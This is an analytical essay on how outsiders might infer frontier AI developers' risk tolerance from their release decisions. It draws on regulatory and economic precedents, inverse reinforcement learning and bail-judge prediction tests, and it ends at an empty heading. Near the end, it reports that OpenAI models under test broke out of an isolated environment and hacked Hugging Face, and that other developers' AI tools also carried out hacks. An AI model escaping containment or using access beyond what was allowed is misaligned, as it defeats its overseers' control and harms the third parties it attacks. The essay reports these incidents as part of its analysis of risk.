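# Inferring AI developers' risk tolerance from their decisions

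## What it means for an AI developer to have a risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the highest risk of catastrophe that a decision-maker will accept for a given benefit. In some industries, a regulator sets this limit in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers can design to such a limit, and outsiders can check whether the design meets it.

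Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have not set a risk tolerance, although their leaders do not treat the danger as remote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's serious risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that careful choices can make the risks "very small", though never exactly zero, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI can be built safely. He does not give a number for "very small". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would know that it could no longer build AI safely.

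OpenAI's position has the same gap. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it imperative to continue building smarter AI. They also propose that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may outstrip people, and they would rather never build it than lose control of it. But they do not settle where the first limit should be, as Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Both companies thus claim to have a stopping point somewhere between no risk and certain disaster, but do not specify it in these statements.

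### A limit that stays implicit

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, reported in 2025 that no AI developer explicitly set a risk tolerance. They meant a tolerance expressed as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, per unit of time, or, where severity is hard to measure, as a numerical probability of a described scenario. They give the example of a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Without such a statement, they argue, each developer defines its tolerance implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

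Any two of a model's capability, the strength of its safeguards and the risk that remains determine the third. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, its developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage below 1%. Someone who knew the capability threshold, the required security level and the risk model, meaning the probability of each step between the model and the harm, could work out the 1%. Campos and colleagues concede that the risk model is hard to build with current methods. They add that few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, so capability is the main thing a developer can vary to stay within its limit. If so, a developer's decisions about what to train and release are much of the evidence about its risk tolerance.

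*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by a team that overlaps with the earlier one, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. None of the twelve expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented a process for setting one. Some specified only the severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. These thresholds show which events the companies want to avoid, but not whether they would accept a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of them. Google DeepMind declined to attach acceptance criteria to its thresholds for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers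 did not intend) because it regarded those thresholds as exploratory.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. A capability threshold is a poor substitute for a risk tolerance because the same capability carries very different risks depending on who can use the model and how well the safeguards work.

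Regulation has begun to push developers to define how much risk they accept. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify. The most likely place for a first numerical threshold is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section headed "Systemic risk acceptance determination". But the expert panel for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, still asked OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before each stage of a model's development. The review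 tests whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, where aviation would use a number.

### Three rules for going or holding

A go or hold decision is a choice between proceeding with a training run or release and delaying or withholding it. Three quantities bear on it:

- r is the developer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe if it goes.
- q is its estimate of the risk if it holds.
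- b is the expected benefit of going, as a fraction of the loss a catastrophe would cause.

Both r and q cover catastrophe from any source over the same period, including rivals' models, so q is rarely zero. The difference r − q is the added risk that comes from the developer's own action. An executive who gives a probability of catastrophe in an interview is stating something like r, a belief about the world. A tolerance is a limit on the risk the speaker will accept, and it can differ greatly from that probability.

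The simplest rule is to go only if the total risk, r, stays below some level. A second rule caps r − q, the risk that going adds to what would exist anyway. A third rule also considers the benefit of going. If a catastrophe causes a loss L and going brings a benefit B, then going is worth B − rL on average and holding is worth −qL. Going is at least as good as holding when B − rL ≥ −qL, which simplifies to b ≥ r − q, where b = B/L. This assumes that the developer cares only about averages. A developer that feared catastrophe beyond its average loss would demand a larger b.

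Suppose that r is 10%, q is 9% and b is 2%. A developer with a 5% cap on r holds, because r is twice its limit. A developer that follows the benefit rule goes ahead, because the benefit is worth 2% of the loss and the added risk, r − q, is only 1%. The two developers decide differently even though they agree on every fact. The cap is not always the stricter rule, as a second set of numbers shows.

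| Rule | r = 10%, q = 9%, b = 2% | r = 4%, q = 0.5%, b = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on r at 5% | hold | go |
| Cap on r − q at 5% | go | go |
| Go if b ≥ r − q | go | hold |

So "tolerance" can mean a level of total risk, a level of added risk, or the amount of added risk a developer will accept per unit of benefit. "This company tolerates 5%" means little unless we know which meaning the speaker intends.

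Each rule has a weakness that the others partly fix. A cap on r can require a developer to hold even when holding achieves little. If q is 9%, for example, the risk stays above the 5% limit whatever that developer does. A cap on r − q avoids this problem, but it can allow many small contributions to add up to a large risk. If ten developers each add one percentage point of risk, each faces r = 10% and q = 9% and goes ahead because its own contribution is small, even though together they produce the 10% risk.

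Developers' own policies have moved between these ideas. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping risks "below acceptable levels", which resembles a cap on r for the risk that passes through its own models. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it said this promise had taken no account of whether other developers would do the same, and argued that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. That brings q into the reasoning. However, Stelling and colleagues had already found a clause in Anthropic's framework under which it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case. OpenAI had a comparable clause.

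The industry calls this kind of comparison marginal risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model, and competitors' models as baselines in use. Only some of these approximate q. For instance, a comparison with what a skilled human can do leaves out what rivals will release next month. Two companies can therefore report the same small marginal risk and mean different things by it.

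The added risk can be negative. Amodei argues that a company run the way Anthropic intends to run could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. A developer that believed this about a particular release would estimate that r is lower than q. By that estimate, the release would satisfy any cap on added risk, and it would satisfy the benefit rule even if it brought no benefit.

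The benefit rule needs a value for b, which depends on whose gains and losses count. A company that weighs its own revenue against its own ruin will get a larger b than one that weighs the same revenue against harm to everybody. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) commits the company to keeping risks "within acceptable levels" while taking the technology's benefits into account, but does not specify how much risk a given benefit justifies. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists acceptable risk-benefit trade-offs among the questions the Forum's members are still working on.

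### Four explanations of a developer's conduct

The three rules apply to one decision at a time. Over a run of decisions, four explanations compete.

A developer with a risk target keeps risk at a fixed level, going faster when safety improves and slower when risk rises. A cap can turn into a target without anyone intending it. If speed is valuable and the cap is 5%, a safeguard that lowers risk to 3% gives the developer a strong reason to build a more capable model and use the remaining room. Campos and colleagues describe a quantitative tolerance this way, as a risk budget that developers may use up to the limit. The OpenAI proposal of November 2026 also works like a target on paper, since Altman and Brockman want the limits on superintelligence to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.

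Under a capability target, the developer aims to reach a given capability by a given date, whatever the risk turns out to be. Bad news about risk does not change the schedule, and better safety methods lower the risk. A developer that holds risk at a target instead uses better safety methods to move faster, so the risk stays the same.

Under a trade-off rule, a developer accepts more risk when the benefit is larger, with no fixed level of either. The simplest such rule is b ≥ r − q. A developer following a trade-off rule might accept three points of added risk for a model that could transform medicine but refuse one point for a slightly better chatbot.

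The remaining possibility is that the decisions are incoherent, meaning that no single stable rule could have produced them. Suppose a developer releases a model in March with r at 6%, q at 3% and b at 2%, then withholds another in June with r at 4% and q and b unchanged. Total and added risk were both lower in June and the benefit was the same, so neither cap nor any trade-off rule fits both choices. A capability target does not fit them either if the developer needed both models to keep to its schedule. A developer can still be consistent if it changes its decision because the evidence changed, for example if it withheld the June model because its estimate of r had risen to 8%.

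### What choices can reveal

The *AI Safety Index* panel concluded that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that diverge from their companies' commercial conduct, so stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. Economists' standard response to this problem is revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they choose when they have alternatives. For example, a commuter who pays for a faster train when a slower, cheaper one runs on the same line shows something about how much she values an hour, whatever she says.

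The condition about alternatives is easy to overlook. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended on national security grounds in June 2026, within days of its public release. An outside observer who recorded the suspension as Anthropic's decision to hold the model back would learn about the Commerce Department's risk tolerance rather than Anthropic's.

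An observer can learn only a limited amount from even a free choice. If a developer that follows the benefit rule releases a model, the observer can conclude that b was at least r − q at the time. This single inequality has three unknowns, and the observer can derive it only by assuming that the developer follows the rule. If the developer instead followed a cap on r, the same release would show only that r was below the cap.

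More observations do not always help. Whether they can is a question of identification, meaning whether the available data, even in unlimited quantity, could single out one explanation. This is a different problem from having a small sample. Suppose someone measured a developer's added risk exactly and found it to be 1%. This fits r = 10% with q = 9%, and equally r = 2% with q = 1%. Repeating the measurement a thousand times would not show whether the developer believes the world is moderately or very dangerous.

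The same problem makes it hard to choose between explanations of a developer's decisions. Two developers might each release a more capable model every six months, while their safeguards improve about as fast as the models grow more dangerous. One has a risk target and would slow down if its safeguards lagged, while the other would keep to its schedule regardless. Their release records would be identical, even after another ten years under these conditions. An observer could tell them apart only if the safeguards fell behind or improved much faster than the danger grew.

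## How accepted risk has been read from choices in other fields

Since the 1960s, engineers and economists have tried to infer accepted risk from behaviour. Some studied the whole American public, and others studied workers, government agencies or individual companies. The results held up best where researchers could watch one decision-maker make many choices and knew the risk figures it used.

### Accident records and what the public accepts

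In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk*, asked how many accidental deaths the American public accepts in return for the benefits of technology. He assumed that society had reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial, error and correction, so national accident records already showed how much risk people would accept. He then compared the risk of death from various activities with an estimate of each activity's benefit, treating voluntary and involuntary activities separately.

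Starr tentatively concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Accepted risk seemed to rise roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also seemed to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for judging other risks.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted curves to Starr's data by computer. For voluntary activities, accepted risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit, instead of Starr's third power. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he had placed that point arbitrarily. Without it, the other three points showed accepted risk rising with roughly the sixth power of benefit. The refitted curves crossed, which made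 any single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk speculative.

The benefit figures were just as unreliable. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen noted that the output of the entire electricity, gas and sanitation sector was only about $100 per person. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the predicted acceptable risk a thousandfold, as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

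*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978) tested the method's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rated the risks and benefits of a list of activities and technologies and said whether the current risks were acceptable. They thought many of the risks were too high, so the risks people lived with were a poor guide to the risks they accepted. When the researchers adjusted each risk to the level respondents would accept, that level was higher for more beneficial activities, as Starr had supposed.

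Such a survey has its own weaknesses, since respondents give up nothing by stating an opinion and members of a civic organisation are not typical of the public. It still undermines the inference that if a risk exists, people accept it. Nobody had offered the public a choice between the current level of risk and a lower one at a stated price.

### Wages for dangerous work

Part of Starr's evidence for the cube law came from miners, whose wages rose with their accident rates. Economists use a more careful version of this comparison to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people require to accept risks that add up to one expected death.

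In an invented example, two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death. If 10,000 people take the riskier job, together they earn $10 million more each year, and on average one more of them dies. The value of a statistical life is therefore $1,000 ÷ 0.0001, or $10 million.

It is hard to find jobs that differ only in risk. Starr used miners' total wages, including what they would earn in a perfectly safe mine. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour, their estimate of basic pay in coal mining in 1967, the cubic relationship became almost a straight line. They also found that large coal mines tended to pay more than small ones and had fewer accidents. Someone who compared mines without allowing for size could conclude that workers accept lower pay for more dangerous work. Economists can control for such differences statistically,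 but only if someone has recorded them.

This inference also assumes that workers know the risk. *Risk within reason* argues that people overreact to some unlikely but vivid dangers and neglect familiar ones, such as those from cars and diet. If the workers in the example believed the extra risk was 1 in 100,000, the same $1,000 would imply a value of $100 million, even though the payroll would be identical.

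Each worker's choice, like a developer's release, gives only a bound. Someone who takes a job with an added 1-in-10,000 chance of death for an extra $1,000 might have accepted $300. A market with many workers and many wage offers narrows the range, because some people turn down each offer. Even then, the estimate applies only to small risks. The same worker would not accept $10 million for certain death, so analysts cannot scale the figure up to a catastrophe.

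Many analysts valued lives by lost earnings rather than by what people would pay for safety. Graham and Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes. Of the 24 that put a dollar value on lives saved, 15 used the earnings people would have lost by dying.

### Regulators deciding on carcinogens

Government agencies are a closer comparison to AI developers, because an identifiable body makes each decision. Agencies also write down their risk estimates. Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, collected 132 decisions by US federal agencies about cancer-causing substances, all made after someone had estimated the risk. Their main measure was the chance that the most exposed person would develop cancer from a lifetime of exposure.

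The agencies always acted above a certain level of risk and never acted below a much lower one. Both levels depended on how many people were exposed.

| People exposed | Always acted above | Never acted below |
|---|---|---|
| A small population | about 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The whole US population | about 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Between these levels, the agencies acted if doing so cost less than $2 million per life saved. This pattern combines two of the rules for deciding whether to go ahead or hold, since the agencies behaved as if they had a cap at high risks and weighed the benefit of allowing the substance against the harm at intermediate risks.

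Travis and colleagues used the agencies' risk estimates as given, even though those estimates were usually upper limits. The estimate for the sweetener saccharin, for example, was 1,200 cancer deaths a year, but the Food and Drug Administration said the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 1,200. This did not matter for their purpose, because the officials had based their decisions on the same estimates. To infer a tolerance, an analyst needs the estimate the decision-maker used, even if it was wrong.

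The thresholds are less well supported. The cost rule is based on only 23 chemicals, and nearly all the decisions behind the final thresholds date from the Reagan administration. The researchers also set the thresholds after seeing the decisions, and didn't test whether a smooth trade-off would fit equally well.

Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, applied that test to a narrower set of decisions. Between 1975 and 1989, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed special reviews of 19 pesticides that were used on food crops and caused cancer in laboratory animals. The agency decided separately for each crop, making 245 decisions, 96 of which were bans. The researchers used a probit model, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how each pesticide's risks and its benefits to growers changed the probability of a ban.

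Both the cancer risk and the cost to growers mattered in the EPA's decisions. The pesticide uses it banned carried an average lifetime cancer risk of about 120 in 10,000 for the people applying the pesticide, compared with 1.5 in 10,000 for the uses it allowed. A ban stood to cost growers an average of $2.9 million in the first year for each use the EPA banned, and $15.7 million for each use it allowed.

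The ratio of the two weights in the model gives the price that the EPA implicitly put on avoiding one case of cancer. In one version of the model, each extra case per million applicators, counted over a working lifetime, had a weight of 0.00067. Each million dollars of growers' benefits had a weight of −0.066. To convert the first weight to a single case in a single year, Cropper and colleagues multiplied it by one million and by 35 years of exposure, then divided by an assumed 10,000 applicators:

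0.00067 × 1,000,000 × 35 ÷ 10,000 = 2.345

2.345 ÷ 0.066 = 35.5

The EPA was therefore acting as if avoiding one case among applicators was worth $35.5 million in 1986 dollars. For people who eat the crops, the figure was $60,000, nearly 600 times less. Cropper and colleagues suggest that officials cared more about applicators because they are a small, identifiable group who face large individual risks. Officials may also have discounted the risk estimates for consumers, which were widely known to be too high.

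The $35.5 million figure has a standard error of $19.5 million, so the data fit values from almost nothing to more than $70 million. The estimate also assumes 10,000 applicators, although according to the paper the number exposed ranges from a few dozen to a few thousand, depending on the crop. With 2,000 applicators, the price would be about $178 million.

The comparison between decision rules is more informative. If the EPA had followed fixed thresholds, it would have banned every use above some level of risk and allowed every use below another, whatever the benefits. Cropper and colleagues found that adding such thresholds did not significantly improve the model, and that there was no level of risk below which the EPA allowed every use. The agency banned the fungicide captan on 44 fruits and vegetables, some at tiny estimated risks, because the benefits were negligible. Bans on such low-risk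 uses can distinguish a trade-off rule from a cap on risk alone, because the cap would have allowed those uses.

The EPA had estimated the applicators' risk for only about half of the 245 uses. Captan alone accounted for 65 of the decisions, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Comments from environmental groups made a ban more likely and comments from growers made it less likely, but adding these comments to the model changed the price per cancer case only slightly.

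The EPA's risk figures also left out the risk from whatever replaced a banned pesticide. Farmers usually switch to another pesticide, which may cause cancer too, so a ban removes only the difference between the two risks. In the notation used for AI developers, the EPA gave r and set q to zero. Cropper and colleagues used these figures anyway, because the officials had relied on them.

The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, examined three decisions by the Food and Drug Administration and the workplace safety regulator. It found the risk assessments generally adequate but could not clearly establish the basis for the decisions that followed.

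### Oil companies choosing where to drill

The closest precedent for estimating a company's risk tolerance comes from oil exploration. Walls and Dyer (1996), in *Risk Propensity and Firm Performance*, inferred petroleum companies' tolerance for financial risk from the risky projects the companies chose to fund. Walls (2006), in *Financial risk-taking and performance*, applied the approach to the 50 largest US-based oil companies from 1983 to 2002, using their public filings.

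The method assumes that a company values money according to the formula u(x) = −e^(−x/R), where x is a gain or loss and R is its risk tolerance in dollars. R is roughly the largest sum for which the company would accept a 50-50 chance of winning that sum or losing half of it. A company with an R of $25 million, for example, would be roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss that won it $25 million or lost it $12.5 million. R is unrelated to r, the probability of catastrophe.

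To estimate R, the analyst needs the chances and payoffs of a project, and the most that the company would pay to take part. Walls describes a well with a 40% chance of making $50 million and a 60% chance of losing $10 million. On average it earns $14 million. The most that a company would pay for it is

C = −R × ln(0.4 × e^(−50/R) + 0.6 × e^(10/R)),

with all amounts in millions of dollars. If R is 25, C is about $1.3 million, and if R is 100, C is about $9.9 million. An analyst who knew that a company would pay at most $1.3 million could therefore work backwards to an R of $25 million.

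Walls reconstructed typical projects from each company's drilling costs, success rates and discoveries, and treated its exploration budget as the most it would pay for them. The average risk tolerance (R) was $15.4 million for domestic exploration and $26.0 million for foreign.

This method's weak point is that it assumes companies pay the most they are willing to pay. A company that buys into the example well for $1.3 million might have paid $9.9 million if the seller had asked. Its true R would then be $100 million, and the estimate of $25 million would be only a lower bound.

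The results for individual companies also raise doubts about whether the method measures a stable attitude. Chevron's average R was $5 million at home and $29 million abroad. Either the company was nearly six times as willing to take risks abroad, or the estimate partly reflects the projects available there. Walls accepts that the gap between domestic and foreign figures in general is partly an artefact, because foreign projects tend to be larger and riskier.

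In interviews, top executives typically state a risk tolerance of about one-sixth of the book value of their company's equity, according to *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004). Walls and Dyer found much smaller tolerances in the companies' actual investments. Managers within one company often differ in their risk tolerance as well.

Smith argues that large companies with diversified shareholders should have much higher risk tolerances than the usual estimates, because each shareholder bears only a small part of any loss. A shareholder who owns 1% of a company, with a personal tolerance of $100,000, would want the company's tolerance to be $10 million. This reasoning applies to losses that shareholders split, such as the cost of a dry well, but not to a catastrophe that harms every shareholder fully, however few shares each one owns.

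### What these studies had to work with

The studies that produced the most usable estimates could draw on three things, and AI developers' decisions supply little of any of them.

| Condition | Where earlier studies found it | What AI developers supply |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar decisions | 245 pesticide uses; budgets covering many wells | Far fewer decisions, usually about models that differ in capability |
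| Risk figures shared by chooser and analyst | Agencies' published cancer estimates; companies' drilling success rates | Test scores and descriptions of safeguards, rarely a probability of catastrophe |
| Outcomes that someone could count | Accidental deaths; successful and dry wells | No record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate |

An analyst could get more decisions to study by pooling several developers, but would have to assume that they have the same risk tolerance. Cropper and colleagues could combine decisions made under five EPA administrators partly because the same law required all of them to weigh risks against benefits. No comparable rule requires AI developers to make decisions in the same way.

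This kind of analysis can work without countable outcomes. Nobody counted the cancers caused by each pesticide, and the EPA usually extrapolated the risks from animal tests. The analysis of its decisions worked because the agency published the numbers it used.

The pesticide researchers also had a complete list of the uses that the EPA allowed and banned. AI developers announce their releases but need not disclose training runs they decided against or models they shelved. A record made up mostly of releases would make a cautious developer look more willing to take risks than it is.

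## The developer's own risk estimate is not observed

Researchers could infer how the EPA weighed cancer cases against benefits to crops because the agency published the risk estimates its officials used. AI developers do not publish r, their own estimate of the risk of catastrophe if they go ahead. Without it, outsiders cannot tell from a model's release whether the developer accepts a high risk or believes the risk is low.

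### Two developers with one record

Suppose developer A believes releasing a model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and it will accept up to 10%. Developer B believes releasing an equivalent model carries a 0.1% risk, and it will accept up to 0.1%. Both release their models, even though A tolerates a hundred times as much risk as B.

A longer record does not separate them, even if it includes a model that both withheld.

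| Model | A's estimate of r | B's estimate of r | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 0.04% | go |
| Second | 10% | 0.1% | go |
| Third | 15% | 0.15% | hold |

Someone who could see the middle columns would place A's cap between 10% and 15% and B's between 0.1% and 0.15%, but an outsider sees only the last column. Any estimates that put the first two models under the cap and the third above it produce the same record. If the developer follows a cap on r, the record shows little more than that it thought the third model more dangerous than the other two.

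The benefit rule, under which a developer goes ahead when b is at least r − q, leaves the same ambiguity. Suppose a release is worth $3 billion to each of two companies. Company A thinks the release adds two percentage points of catastrophe risk, and it values a catastrophe as a $100 billion loss, roughly the loss of the company itself. Company B thinks the release adds 0.02 percentage points, and it values a catastrophe as a $10 trillion loss because it includes the harm to everyone else. Both expect $2 billion in losses from the added risk, so both go ahead, although A thinks the release is more dangerous and gives less weight to a catastrophe.

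If researchers convinced both companies that r was really 1%, A would carry on under its cap and B would stop under its own. A government worried about B could therefore make progress by funding better risk research, but it would need a rule to restrain A. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely also depends on an estimate that nobody outside the company can see.

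### Separating aims from reasoning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. They divide the agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores every action the agent could take in every situation. The planner, p, turns those scores into behavior, and it covers everything about how the agent reasons, including its biases and false beliefs. The agent's policy, π, is the action it takes in each situation. A planner and a reward function together explain the agent if p(R) = π.

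Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly. In our case, this would mean knowing what the developer would decide about every possible model, including models it will never build. Even so, they prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, they choose a planner that outputs the policy whatever reward function it receives.

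Take an invented developer that releases a model when its safety tests come back clean and withholds the model when they do not. Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions give three complete explanations of its conduct:

- The developer wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. Here R is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it.
- The developer wants exactly what it does. R is 1 for the action it takes in each situation and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the highest score.
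- The developer wants the opposite of what it does and always picks the worst option by its own standards. R is −1 for the action it takes and 0 for the rest, and the planner picks the lowest score.

All three predict the same decision in every situation, so further observation cannot rule any of them out.

A preference for simplicity cannot exclude any of the three explanations above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it down. A program that writes down the simplest planner and reward function that fit the agent needs only a little extra code to run the planner on the reward function and produce the policy. A little more code turns the policy into any of the three explanations. Each is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation available.

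Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code and leaves the policy unchanged. So for any sensible account of what an agent wants, there is another, about as simple, in which it wants exactly the opposite.

The result assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, and someone could design a strange language in which they are not. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the account a reasonable person would give is probably more complex than the three odd ones, because it has to include detailed information about human biases. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer.

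One objection is that nobody seriously believes a company wants the opposite of everything it does. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people routinely judge one another's aims and often reach the same judgement. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which aims are plausible and what behaviour is roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't be derived from behaviour alone.

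It is reasonable to assume that an AI developer wants to avoid catastrophe and usually picks the option it thinks better. This assumption rules out the three strange explanations, but it does not distinguish developer A from developer B, because both want to avoid catastrophe and both act sensibly on what they believe. To choose between them, an analyst also needs an assumption about the developer's beliefs.

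### Catching a mistaken prediction

One possible approach is to assume that the decision-maker predicts accurately, and then look for decisions that no accurate predictor would make. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) shows when such decisions can be identified. One of its examples is a judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial, based on how likely the judge thinks the defendant is to miss their court date.

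An outsider can see the defendant's age, charge and criminal record, the judge's decision and, if the judge releases the defendant, whether he returns to court. The outsider cannot see what the judge noticed in the courtroom, how she weighs a missed court date against a needless detention, or what the people she detained would have done if released.

A judge who predicts accurately and weighs those two errors against each other will release defendants whose chance of missing court is below some threshold, which is her tolerance. The threshold may vary with characteristics she cares about for their own sake, such as a defendant's race or age. But among defendants alike in those respects, she should not release a group that misses court more often than another group she detains.

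Comparing the groups requires some idea of how many detained defendants would have missed court, and differences in leniency between judges can help show this. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants of the same race with no earlier missed court dates, and 12 of the 60 miss court. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 comparable defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss court. Even if all ten he detained would have missed court, at most 28 in every 100 such defendants would do so. The strict judge's released defendants account for 12 of those 28, so at most 16 of the 40 she detained, or 40%, would have missed court.

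Suppose the strict judge also releases defendants of the same race with long records of missed dates, and 50% of them miss court. She has ranked the two groups wrongly, and no threshold can explain her choices. If only 30% of them had missed court, her choices would be consistent with accurate predictions, and an analyst could infer from those choices alone that her risk tolerance lies somewhere between 30% and 40%.

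The method depends on two assumptions, and Rambachan proves that it fails if either is missing.

An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some factor changes one unobserved quantity and leaves the others alone. For a bail judge, a defendant's record of missed court dates may change her prediction but not how much she minds each kind of error. Without this assumption, she might be more forgiving towards people with long records, detaining them only above a 55% risk of missing court and everyone else above 30%. If she may have noticed something useful in court that the data don't record, a threshold that can vary freely between defendants can account for any set of choices.

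The other is a limit on what the missing outcomes could have been, which the lenient judge provided in the example. Without a limit, all 40 detained defendants might have been about to flee, and the judge who detained them might have known it from something she saw in the courtroom.

New York City met these conditions well enough for a test, because courts there assign judges to cases more or less at random within each courtroom and shift. In the working paper version, Rambachan (2022) used arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. Of the 265 judges in his main sample, he tested the 25 who had heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. He repeated the test under different assumptions about which characteristics might affect a judge's preferences.

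| Characteristics allowed to affect preferences | Judges whose decisions failed the test |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 32% |

These figures allow for the false alarms that come from testing many judges at once. He concludes from them that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, although he tested the busiest judges rather than a random sample. The beliefs of the judges who made these mistakes responded too little to the difference between the defendants with the lowest and highest predicted risk.

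Rambachan tests accurate prediction and the exclusion restriction together, so a test can fail because either one is violated. A judge who sympathised with some group for a reason outside Rambachan's list could fail despite predicting accurately. Rambachan varied the list partly to see how much the conclusion depended on it.

### Why the bail method does not carry over

In the AI version, the developer corresponds to the judge, models to the defendants and a catastrophe to a missed court date. No released model has caused a catastrophe, so the rate among released models is zero. Nobody knows what the withheld models would have done, so their rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The calculation that put the invented judge's threshold between 30% and 40% therefore puts the developer's tolerance between 0% and 100%.

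A longer run of safe releases would help less than it seems. If each release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, a developer would still have about a 37% chance of making 100 releases without one (0.99^100). A developer that believed the risk was 0.01% could easily see the same clean record and take it as confirmation.

The other requirements are not met either. No lottery assigns the same unreleased model to OpenAI and to Google DeepMind for separate decisions, and no developer has made close to 5,000 comparable decisions. The exclusion restriction is also hard to justify, because most things that change a model's danger also change its value. For example, a model that is better at finding software flaws is more dangerous and sells better. The best candidate for an instrument would be news that raises a developer's estimate of risk without affecting its revenue or its rivals' plans, such as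 the discovery that its own monitoring misses a certain kind of misbehaviour. Even then, fixing the monitoring would probably take time and money.

A deeper difficulty is that the outcome itself is hard to define. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) compares AI with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug damages the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how to count it, but not how often the drug causes it. In frontier AI, the paper argues, analysts cannot list the events to which they would assign probabilities. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. A developer's r should cover all three, but its staff can estimate the risk only of catastrophes they have thought of. Two developers could therefore report the same r with different lists of disasters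 in mind.

Smaller failures do have outcomes that someone can record. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that models OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment in July 2026 hacked another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic and Meta soon acknowledged hacks by their own AI tools. If a developer had written down beforehand how likely such an escape was, outsiders could now score that prediction. A good score would show skill at predicting escapes from test environments, but using it to judge the developer's estimates of catastrophe would require assuming that the same skill applies to both.

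### What leaders' stated probabilities refer to

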